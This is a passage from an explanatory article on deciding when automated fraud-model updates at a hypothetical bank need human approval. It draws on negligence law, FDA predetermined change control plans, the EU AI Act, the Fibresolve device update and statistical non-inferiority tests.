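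If every candidate has the same p, d, H and c, then under the inequality the bank should review all of them or none. The statistician W. E. Deming derived this result for inspecting manufactured parts. Papadakis found several cases in which factories followed Deming's criterion, and stresses its critical assumption that someone monitors the process continuously and no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. For the bank, the process is out of control on a night when the data feed breaks. The usual 1.2% no longer applies, so the pipeline should stop promoting candidates and call someone.

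Reviewing only some candidates can be best when errors spread. In the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, each unreviewed action does more harm as more of the others go unreviewed. If this effect raises the harm at the bank by a tenth when nothing is reviewed, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the candidates, but that saves only about 20 cents per candidate compared with reviewing none. A better reason to review a random sample is to estimate p and d.

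American negligence law contains an older version of the inequality. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when the barge broke loose and sank. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of injury times the gravity of the injury. Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that the relevant probability is the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of injury, which at the bank is p × d.

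Hand did not blame the attendant's absence for the barge breaking loose, because he saw no reason to think that the men checking the mooring lines would have listened to an attendant. But an attendant on board would have found the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. By the bank's figures, too, having someone ready to respond is better than having someone approve each nightly promotion.

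### What the formula leaves out

H is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. Suppose one harmful candidate in 20 lets a new kind of fraud through for three weeks, at a cost of $1 million. The average H rises to about $61,000, and approval seems to be worth $221. But the reviewer relies on the same late labels as the promotion test, so she will probably miss these candidates. If she catches 30% of the ordinary failures and none of the expensive ones, approval is worth only $41. The bank should therefore calculate p × d × H separately for each kind of harm and add the results. Where d is close to zero, limiting the total damage will help more than requiring approval.

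The formula also doesn't account for who bears the harm. When a payment is refused, the bank may lose a small fee while the customer misses a flight, so H has to include the customer's loss. Weil argues that even a perfectly applied Hand formula lets people impose "reasonable" risks on others without compensation, and that this leads to too much risky activity. Courts ask whether a driver took enough care, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Similarly, the bank could approve or automate each promotion correctly without ever asking whether retraining nightly rather than weekly is worth the extra risk to its customers.

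*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a California Law Review article, objects to adding up losses across people at all. It proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. For the bank, that means weighing a reviewer's time against the risk to a customer stranded abroad with no other card, without averaging that customer's loss with the brief annoyance of thousands of others.

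Some limits should be kept out of the calculation. If the law forbids the bank to refuse customers because of their ethnicity, catching more fraud doesn't make it legal to do so. Lonkar handles such limits with separate gates. Each critical kind of error has its own maximum, and a system that exceeds one is ineligible for automatic processing however good its overall score. The bank should apply p × d × H only to candidates that have passed every gate.

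### Letting permission grow with the record

A good record is a reason to lower p, and therefore to review less. In May 2026, AI developers, government safety institutes and academics met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for AI safety research. A companion report to their consensus, on the risks of AI agents, supports graduated autonomy. Under this approach, people approve an agent's actions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the actions are, and the approval requirements relax as the agent demonstrates reliability. The report also acknowledges that governance frameworks and regulation lag behind this practice.

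*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents that write software, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent must achieve certain measured results to reach each level, and it automatically loses that level if the results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. It also recommends testing agents repeatedly, because their reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions change.

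The bank can work out how good a record it would need. Approval stops paying once p falls below c / (d × H), which is 1.4% for nightly candidates and 0.17% for a new type of model. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, give the number of consecutive successes that would support such a claim. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

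N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

Ten clean approvals, a common rule of thumb, are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25.9% at 95% confidence. The number required is 215 for the bank's nightly candidates and 1,796 for a new type of model. If the pipeline trains one model of the new type every night, reaching 1,796 takes nearly five years.

### Does a good record cover rare conditions?

Even these numbers overstate the evidence, because the formula assumes independent trials. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without an error. The bank's 40 models could produce that many promotions in 75 nights. But the models share a data feed and a promotion test, so one fault can spoil a whole night's candidates. If each night counts as one trial, the bank needs more than eight years without an error. Even then, those years might not include the kind of attack or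 broken feed that the bank most needs to know about.

Taneja and Weber add that if a reviewer has been rejecting the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer, while the bank needs to know what would happen without her. They also note that each separate permission is another chance to grant one wrongly. If all 40 models were just bad enough to deserve no permission, each would still have a 5% chance of passing, so about two would get permission. Their scheme, which is built into software from the company they work for, never lets agents earn the right to deploy unattended, because an irreversible action can't be undone however good the agent's record is.

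In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) accept that past success can't guarantee safety, so they let it widen permission only below a ceiling that no record can raise. The system can narrow its own permission at any time, but widening it requires evidence, preferably from a source the agent doesn't control. Certain changes, such as a new tool or a different task, suspend the permission.

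For the bank, the ceiling could be a maximum share of traffic. If a new type of model handles only a tenth of payments, H falls from $100,000 to about $10,000 and approval is worth $36, so the bank can let the pipeline update the model within that tenth without waiting five years. A person would still have to approve a larger share. Whether a regulator will accept such a ceiling in advance is a separate legal question. The permission should lapse when someone changes the promotion test or the features, because the record then describes a different pipeline.

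This reply works only for harm that the ceiling limits. Zhang and Zhang's proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every effect the agent can have. That assumption would fail at the bank if a marketing team quietly read fraud scores from a log file. Still, Taneja and Weber's ban seems too strict for nightly promotions that the bank can reverse quickly and that can't exceed a cap on blocked payments. The ban is more convincing for changes to the cap itself.

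### Sorting the bank's decisions

In the table, "automatic with notice" means that the pipeline acts at once and alerts a named person who can reverse the action.

| Decision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept data that pass all checks | Automatic | The decision recurs every night, and later checks can still stop a bad candidate. |
| Refuse data that fail a check | Automatic with notice | Waiting a night is cheap, but someone has to repair the feed. |
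| Retrain a model | Automatic | A candidate affects no customer until it goes live. |
| Promote a nightly candidate under normal conditions | Automatic, with a random sample for later review | Approval is worth $43 and costs $50. |
| Promote a nightly candidate that other models depend on, in a fixed order | Automatic with notice | A fault can spread to models whose own tests found nothing wrong. |
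| Promote a new type of model, or raise its share of traffic above the ceiling | Approval required | Approval is worth $360 and costs $50. |
| Roll back to the last good version | Automatic with notice | Delay costs $2,000 an hour, and the rollback may fail. |
| Start a hold | Automatic with notice | It stops further damage, but the models slowly go out of date. |
| End a hold before its conditions are met | Approval required | The original fault may still be there. |
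| Change which model scores which payments, the blocking score, or the shared features and tables | Approval required | One mistake can affect many models or customers at once, and such changes are rare enough to review. |
| Change a decision rule, a cap or any entry in this table | Approval required, whatever the record | Otherwise the pipeline could widen its own permission. |

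## Approving a range of changes in advance

The bank's pipeline may promote ordinary nightly candidates on its own, but somebody has to decide what counts as ordinary. A model retrained on another day's payments clearly does, while one that reads customers' locations for the first time probably doesn't. The bank can settle such questions with a pre-approved range, which is a set of changes that a person or a regulator authorises in advance, along with the method for making them and the conditions they must meet. The pipeline may make any change inside the range but must wait for approval to make any other.

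Reviewers then examine the range instead of each candidate. If five people each spent a 40-hour week reviewing the range (an illustrative figure, like all the bank's numbers here), their time would average 49 seconds for each of the year's 14,600 promotions, compared with ten minutes for even a brief look at each candidate. The time saved is worthwhile only if the range excludes most of the changes that a good reviewer would have rejected.

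Medical regulators have developed this idea in the most detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them, and a manufacturer must generally apply again before it makes a significant change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,678 devices that the FDA had approved through its most demanding route by the end of 2024. Their manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements for later changes, or about 32 per device. (The paper prints the average as 3177, apparently without its decimal point.) *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 162 days for the machine learning devices authorised in 2024, long enough for a manufacturer that retrained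 its model every month to produce five newer versions.

In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the FDA authorises both, changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the new edition describes the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), writing for the law firm Ballard Spahr, explain that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. The guidance isn't binding and submitting a plan is optional, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow it.

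### The three parts of an FDA plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer may retrain the model on new data of the same kind to improve performance. It may change the inputs, for example to accept scans from another make of machine or to add the patient's age. It may also tailor the device to a subgroup of its existing patients once it has more data on them. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether all devices will change in the same way, and whether software or people will make the changes.

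The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. This part most resembles the rules of a pipeline, and it has four components:

- Data: where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will establish the right answers, and how it will keep the test data away from training. If it plans to use the same test data repeatedly, it should explain how it will stop its developers from learning too much about them.
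- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and whether a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift starts the work.
- Evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device.
- Update procedure: how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them about it, how it monitors the results, and whether it has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

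If a new version fails its evaluation, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a fault in the test itself. A bank that copies this rule should have somebody outside the development team confirm the cause, because a team that wants its version to pass has a reason to blame something unrelated.

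The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the tests control those risks. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include only one of the changes. It also covers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. A reviewer who approved one update at a time would have little reason to ask about combinations.

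A hypothetical example from the FDA shows how specific a plan has to be. Software in an intensive care unit analyses patients' heart signals and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight to hospitals. Another version can also predict instability before it begins, with no loss of sensitivity and no more false alarms. This improvement falls outside the plan, which contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise it.

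### Automatic updates and changes outside the plan

The guidance covers devices whose software updates the model without human involvement, a process the FDA calls continuous learning. FDA staff confirmed this in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), and urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with them before applying. The FDA promises only to consider these plans. It regards automatic updates as more complex and weighs the benefits and risks of each device, the proposed changes and its own experience with similar plans. It suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on automatic updates, but leaves them to propose the limits themselves.

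If a change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer follows the ordinary rules, which may or may not require a new submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer departed from the planned method, or the new version missed its pass mark, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. A manufacturer that deviates from its plan and sells the device anyway will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

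Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too, so a manufacturer can't use its plan to authorise a wider one. The bank's table of decisions follows the same principle. The FDA doesn't intend to review changes again if they follow the plan, although the manufacturer has to summarise them in its next submission. The first review therefore has to be especially careful, since a mistake in the plan could affect every later update.

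Manufacturers have been slow to take up the option. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries of all 168 machine learning devices it authorised in 2024 and found plans in 28 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, and 17 came from American companies. Carvalho and colleagues report 53 devices of all kinds with plans up to the end of 2024, of which only 15 use AI. The two counts of AI devices can't both be right, since the lower one covers a longer period. The higher one seems more reliable, because Almarie and colleagues explain how they extracted it. The FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December 2024, so most of these manufacturers had only the April 2023 draft to work from. Neither count measures how many companies used their plans, or how many plans allow automatic updates.

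### The Fibresolve update

The American company Imvaria has published a detailed account of an update under its change plan. Its software, Fibresolve, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, which sometimes requires a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve and its change plan in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

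Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath), and combines the two models' outputs. If any of these three extra facts is missing, the decision is based on version 1 alone.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original device's pass marks of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of IPF patients that the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF that it correctly clears. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 with a margin of ten percentage points, which means the data had to rule out, at the chosen level of confidence, a loss of ten points or more on either measure. The margin came from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance.

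Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two American centres, so neither version had easier cases. Of these patients, 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. They were the patients from the main study of version 1, and neither version had been trained on them. Panels of doctors had determined the diagnoses, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the patients.

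| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity on all 300 patients was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. Its specificity was 1.4 points higher, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 3.7 points higher. Both intervals exclude a loss anywhere near ten points, but both include zero, so the study doesn't establish that version 2 is better.

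Version 2 found three more people with IPF and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions classified ten patients differently, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Under the canary rule of Sadeghian and colleagues, that gives z = (8 − 2) / √10 = 1.9, which is enough to promote version 2. But if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

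The study has other weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that retesting on the same 300 patients isn't independent validation. The records date from 2005 to 2018, so the study didn't test either version on today's scanners and patients. Both versions detected only 11.8% of the IPF patients whose lung function was still good, so the extra information didn't help detect the mildest disease.

Even so, the plan worked as intended. Imvaria had to meet standards it couldn't adjust after seeing the results, and it didn't need a new submission for a modest change. But it made one deliberate update and had time to study it, so its experience is only weak evidence about a pipeline that promotes 40 models a night.

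### European law and bank supervisors

The European Union's AI Act reaches a similar result through a definition. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. (A substantial modification can also change who is legally responsible for the system.)

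Carvalho and colleagues object that the Act doesn't clearly define "substantial" and gives too little guidance on handling planned changes. The Act does contain a definition, but they are right that it has nothing like the FDA's modification protocol. They note that Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject. Unlike the FDA's scheme, the Act also lets providers of many kinds of high-risk system carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they can plan future changes without outside approval.

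The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even if the hypothetical bank had European customers, the duties would probably not apply to its fraud models, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. That exclusion might not cover the marketing team's use of fraud scores to decide credit limits.

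Bank supervisors leave more to the banks. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, in supervisory statement SS1/23, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, in Guideline E-23, both bring models that recalibrate themselves under a bank's model risk management. They expect the bank to control and monitor these models in proportion to the risk. Neither document has an equivalent of the FDA's plan, and nor does the American guidance, SR 26-2, so the regulator doesn't authorise future changes to a fraud model. The bank has to write its own range of permitted changes and ask its independent model experts to approve it.

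### A pre-approved range for the bank

The range below would fit on one page. The "original version" of a model is the one a person approved when the range took effect. The bank keeps a frozen copy of it and runs it on the same recent payments as each new candidate. That way, if holiday shopping makes every model block more payments, the bank won't mistake the increase for a change in the candidate.

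| Item | What the range allows |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Nightly retraining of the 40 existing fraud models, and promotion of the resulting candidates |
| Data sources | The bank's own payment records and cardholders' disputes, once they have passed the nightly checks |
| Features | Each model's current list, with nothing added or removed |
| Model types | Each model's current type, with training settings inside written limits. A new type needs approval, and then handles at most a tenth of payments until a person raises its share. |
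| Promotion test | The candidate catches at least as much fraud as the live model and the original version on last month's labelled payments. |
| Largest score shift in one night | The share of payments scoring above 0.9, the blocking score, differs from the live model's share by at most 10%. |
| Largest score shift in total | The share differs from the original version's by at most 25%, and the two versions make different decisions on at most one payment in 2,000. |
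| Subgroup limits | For each listed group of customers, the blocked share is at most 25% above the original version's. |
| Limit for all 40 models together | The blocked share is at most 10% above what the 40 original versions would block. |
| If a candidate falls outside | The pipeline keeps the live model, records the failure and alerts the pipeline owner. |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after approval, or as soon as someone changes the promotion test, the features or the data sources |
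| Who may change the range | The pipeline owner proposes a change, and the independent model experts approve or reject it. The pipeline and the engineers who run it can't change anything on this page. |

The pipeline owner is the named person accountable for the decision rules and their results across all 40 models. The share of payments a candidate blocks must be within 10% of the live model's share and within 25% of the original version's. For example, if the original version and the live model both block 1 payment in 1,000, tonight's candidate may block between 0.9 and 1.1 per 1,000. Candidates on later nights may move further from the original, but must stay between 0.75 and 1.25 per 1,000.

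In the FDA's terms, the lines on data, features and model types describe the modifications, and the test and limits are part of the protocol. The bank should add an impact assessment, which would need more than a page. The assessment should explain, for example, how a change to the merchant model would affect the other models and in which order their candidates may go live.

The limits also need enough data to be reliable. In a customer group that makes 10,000 payments during the comparison period, a model that blocks one payment in 1,000 would block about ten. Three extra blocked payments, which could easily happen by chance, would break the 25% limit. The bank could compare small groups over a longer period, or have a person review them every month.

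The limit for all the models together is stricter than the limit for each one, because a 25% rise would be tolerable in one model but not in all 40 at once.

### Do small steps add up to an unreviewed system?

The main objection to approving changes in advance is that many small, permitted steps can produce a system that nobody has reviewed. The bank's figures show how serious this is. Suppose each night's candidate blocks 1% more payments than the live model. It passes the nightly limit of 10% easily, and so does the next one. If the original version blocks a share s of payments, the share after n nights is

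s × 1.01ⁿ

After a year, the model blocks almost 38 of every 1,000 payments, up from one, although each nightly change was a tenth of the limit. A human reviewer who compared each candidate with the previous night's model could easily miss the increase too, because no single night's change looks unusual.

A limit on the total change from the original version prevents this. With a limit of 25%, the pipeline rejects the candidate on the 23rd night and alerts the pipeline owner.

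Fibresolve's plan has a similar safeguard. Its pass marks are fixed, and Imvaria compares each new version with the one the FDA authorised. If each version had to be non-inferior only to the one before, three updates that each lost four points of sensitivity might all pass, and together they would reduce it from 41% to 29%. The law applies the same principle to new products. Many devices reach the market because their manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless it has cleared the modified device in a later submission. This prevents a manufacturer from using changes the FDA never reviewed individually as the starting point for its next product.

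The drawback of this remedy is that the original version becomes outdated. After a year of new fraud tricks, catching as much fraud as the original may be easy, and staying close to it may be a mistake, because a good candidate should make different decisions when a fraud ring changes its methods. The cumulative limit may therefore stop the pipeline just when the bank most needs an update. When a candidate hits the limit, the bank should review it quickly and not assume it is faulty. The bank could also add fixed pass marks like Fibresolve's, such as a minimum share of fraud caught, which don't become easier as the original gets worse.

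If the reviewers are satisfied, they approve the candidate as the new original version, and the count starts again from zero. Changes can still add up across resets, though more slowly. Four resets, each after a rise of 25%, would multiply the share of blocked payments by 2.4. The reviewers should therefore see how the candidate compares with every earlier original, including the first, before they agree to a reset.

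A limit on totals can also miss a change in who is affected. Both versions of Fibresolve identified 63 of the 300 patients as having IPF, so a count of positive results would have shown no change, even though the versions gave different results for ten people. At the bank, a candidate could block as many payments as the original but affect customers in one region instead of another. The bank's range therefore limits the number of decisions that differ from the original's and the share of payments blocked in each group, as well as the total.

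Cumulative limits answer the objection only for the quantities they cover, and only as well as the tests can measure them. Repeated approvals can lower quality even when each candidate passes its test. The limits may also omit a harm that nobody thought of, such as harm to a group of customers missing from the list. The approval has an expiry date to address such cases. Once a year, even if no candidate has come near a limit, the independent experts should review the 40 live models as if the bank were about to use them for the first time. Until they approve a new range, the pipeline keeps the current models and promotes nothing by itself.

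## Testing a new model before it takes over

The pre-approved range is only as good as the promotion test inside it. The hypothetical bank's test is short: a candidate must catch at least as much fraud as the live model and the original version on last month's labelled payments. That doesn't say how sure the bank has to be, and with 14,600 candidates a year even a small error rate produces many mistakes. (The bank's figures in this section are again illustrative.)

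### Two kinds of error

A promotion test can promote a candidate that is worse than the live model, or reject one that is at least as good. Suppose 20% of the nightly candidates, or 2,920 a year, are worse than the models they would replace, and 5% of these pass. The bank then makes 146 bad promotions a year. If all 11,680 other candidates pass too, it makes 11,826 promotions, of which 1.2% are bad. The earlier estimate of the value of a reviewer's approval used this figure. The percentage depends on the candidates as well as the test. If half the candidates were worse, 365 of them would pass the same test, making up 4.8% of all promotions.

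No real test passes every sound candidate, and a stricter pass mark rejects more of them. The table shows the trade-off for a test on which the scores of sound and unsound candidates each follow a bell curve. The gap between the two curves is set to match the 5% row. A bad promotion costs $12,000, as before. Rejecting a sound candidate costs $500, the price of running an older model for one more night.

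| Worse candidates that pass | Sound candidates that pass | Bad promotions a year | Sound candidates rejected a year | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 29 | 3,200 | $1.95 million |
| 2% | 81% | 58 | 2,230 | $1.82 million |
| 5% | 90% | 146 | 1,168 | $2.34 million |
| 10% | 95% | 292 | 584 | $3.80 million |

The customary 5% is not the cheapest choice here. But if the bank could roll back within an hour, a bad promotion would cost only $2,000, and 5% and 10% would tie for cheapest. So how strict the test should be depends on how good the bank's monitoring is.

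The choice of error rates also depends on how the bank weighs a customer stranded at a petrol station against a night of slightly worse fraud detection, which is not a statistical question. Engineers who earn credit for shipping new models have a reason to prefer a lenient test, and if nobody chooses the error rates, a software library's default applies. The pipeline owner should therefore write down both rates and the reasons for them, and the independent model experts should approve them along with the rest of the range.

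### Allowing a small, stated loss

The bank's present rule compares two scores and makes no allowance for luck. A candidate exactly as good as the live model fails it about half the time, and one that is slightly worse passes almost as often. A non-inferiority test, like the one Fibresolve passed, instead has to rule out a loss larger than a stated margin. Let D be the candidate's measured score minus the live model's, σ the standard error of D (the typical size of its chance error), and ε the margin. The pipeline promotes the candidate if

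D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

The factor 1.645 means that a candidate worse by exactly the margin passes 5% of the time.

Suppose last month's labelled payments include 2,000 frauds. The live model caught 1,600 of them and the candidate caught 1,590, so the difference in detection rate, D, is −0.5 percentage points. Both models scored the same payments, so only the frauds that one caught and the other missed add to the chance error in D. The live model alone caught 50 and the candidate alone caught 40, so the standard error, σ, is about √90 / 2,000, or 0.47 points. D − 1.645σ is then about −1.3 points. With a margin of two points, the candidate passes because −1.3 is above −2.

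Now suppose there were only 200 frauds, with five caught by the live model alone and four by the candidate alone. D is still −0.5, but σ is 1.5 points and the left side is −3.0, so the candidate fails. It may still be good enough, but the bank has too little evidence to show that.

A common alternative, the "no detected harm" rule, blocks a candidate only when the data show that it is worse. This changes the minus sign before 1.645σ to a plus, so the test is easier to pass when there is less data. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give an example in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* in which a candidate is 0.20 worse, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The "no detected harm" rule releases this candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

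The bank should accept a small drop in the score on the old test because a candidate trained on newer payments may recognise tricks too recent to appear among the labelled payments, and the test doesn't measure that. But for a model that faces 2,000 frauds a month, a two-point drop means missing 40 more of them. The pipeline owner should be willing to defend that margin before seeing which candidates pass.

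### Groups of customers and minimum standards

An average can rise while the result for one group of customers falls. To guard against this, the bank can set a margin for each group and promote a candidate only if it passes the test for every group. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the chance of releasing a candidate that exceeds any group's margin at 5% or less, however many groups there are, because the candidate has to pass the test for the group it harms. In a simulation with 32 groups, where the candidate was just beyond the margin for one group, this rule released it in 2.6% of trials. The "no detected harm" rule, with the usual adjustment for 32 comparisons, released it in 99.7%.

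Requiring a candidate to pass in every group can block good models. If a sound candidate has a 95% chance of passing in each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, it passes in all of them only 36% of the time. Small groups make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues applied a cautious version of their test to models that read handwritten digits, the test kept the old model in every run, even when further training had improved average accuracy. They had about 36 test examples of each digit and a margin of three points, but their formula allows for a chance error of about 41 points with so few examples. A bank that used this version for small groups of customers might never promote a new model.

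All these tests compare a candidate with another model, which helps only if that model is good. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* makes the same point about medicine, where showing that one unproven treatment is about as good as another does little to advance knowledge. The bank should therefore add absolute standards, such as requiring every live model to catch at least 70% of fraud and block at most two payments in 1,000. If the candidate misses a standard that the live model meets, the pipeline keeps the live model. If both miss it, keeping the live model isn't safe either, and the pipeline should alert a person.

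### How quality declines one approval at a time

If each new model is allowed to perform slightly worse than the one it replaces, the losses can add up over a series of promotions, even when each is within the allowed margin. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep when it happens across a series of non-inferiority trials. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo.

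Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how medical software can get worse over a series of updates made without a new review. They accepted an update if it was at most five points worse on sensitivity and on specificity, and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every update met the rule, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

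A policy that compared each proposed update only with the latest approved model accepted about nine updates over 200 time steps. Sensitivity ended at 71.5% and specificity at 71.9%, whereas both would have been about 79% without any updates.

Comparing every proposal with the first version solves that problem, but it can let through models that beat the first version and are still worse than ones already approved. In a second simulation, where the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, the policy kept approving such models. It ended at 74.9% on both measures, against 80.1% for the policy that compared proposals only with the latest model. This is a good reason for the bank's range to require both comparisons.

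The paper also proposes two policies with guarantees. The first requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far, on data collected after the developer proposed the candidate. The tests start with the oldest model and stop at the first failure. Each candidate's tests use up part of an error budget. In the simulations, this budget kept the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. The second policy is less strict and restores some of the budget whenever a model proves better than the previous benchmark. In the simulation of gradual decline, each policy approved about one update and ended within about a point of the original model.

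For 40 models with a decision every night, a limit of 0.2 would allow almost 200 bad approvals a year. The guarantee can also lower average performance. When the simulated developer retrained on more and more data, so that most updates were improvements, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 82.5% under the first policy and 92.2% under a policy that approved everything, although both finished at about 95%.

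A more serious weakness is that these methods are guaranteed to limit errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. Feng and colleagues had already simulated a case in which two models alternated as the better one. Their first policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if the model had never been updated. Fraud rings change their methods on purpose, so the bank can't assume that its data will keep the same distribution. The 2020 paper suggests that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years and leave quick updates to the automatic policy in between. The yearly expiry of the bank's range serves the same purpose.

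### Can a budget cover thousands of promotions?

The bank could set a limit of one bad promotion a year on average. Then only one in 2,920 worse candidates, or 0.034%, could pass, and the factor 1.645 in the test would rise to about 3.4. To keep passing 90% of sound candidates, the bank would need about two and a half times as many labelled frauds. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the 146-fold cut in the pass rate for worse candidates.

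Two newer papers reach similar conclusions in more general settings. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) divides one error budget among an unlimited series of promotions by giving the kth test a share proportional to 1/k². The number of labels needed per test then grows only with the logarithm of k. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) plans a schedule of updates with a limit on the expected number that turn out worse than their predecessors. Cutting that limit to a tenth adds a roughly fixed amount to the wait between updates.

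Balachandran's error budget limits how often the test wrongly certifies a candidate as being within the margin, but not the losses the margin permits, so I think he claims too much when he writes that it rules out bio-creep. If each of 365 updates lost a tenth of a point, all 365 certificates would be correct and the model would still have lost 36.5 points. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own test, and recommend a fixed reference version or a limit on the total loss. The bank needs both the error budget and a limit on the total loss.

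Zhou and colleagues' analysis also gives reason to question nightly updates. More frequent updates deliver improvements sooner but create more chances to install a worse model. The best waiting time grows with the square of the noise, so if improvements are half as large relative to their random variation, the wait should be about four times as long. The analysis assumes that the population stays the same and that new models are better on average, so it understates the harm of waiting when fraudsters are active. Still, the bank could easily check whether candidates trained weekly beat the live model more clearly than nightly ones do.

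### Using the same test data again

Test data become less reliable with reuse, but everything so far has assumed that they are new to the candidate. Suppose the pipeline trains 20 versions of a model every night and submits the one with the best test score. That version is probably good, but it is probably also lucky, so its score is too high. This happens even though none of the 20 versions saw the test data during training.

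Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested rules for accepting model updates on five collections of real and synthetic tasks. The "naive" rule accepted the chosen update if its validation score was any higher than the current model's. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates it accepted were no better than the current model on data held out from the start. This share was 38% to 64% among updates with validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with gains above two points. Sunaryono's alternative rule chooses an update on two thirds of the data and judges it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. Under this rule, only 0% to 1.7% of accepted updates were no better than the current model.

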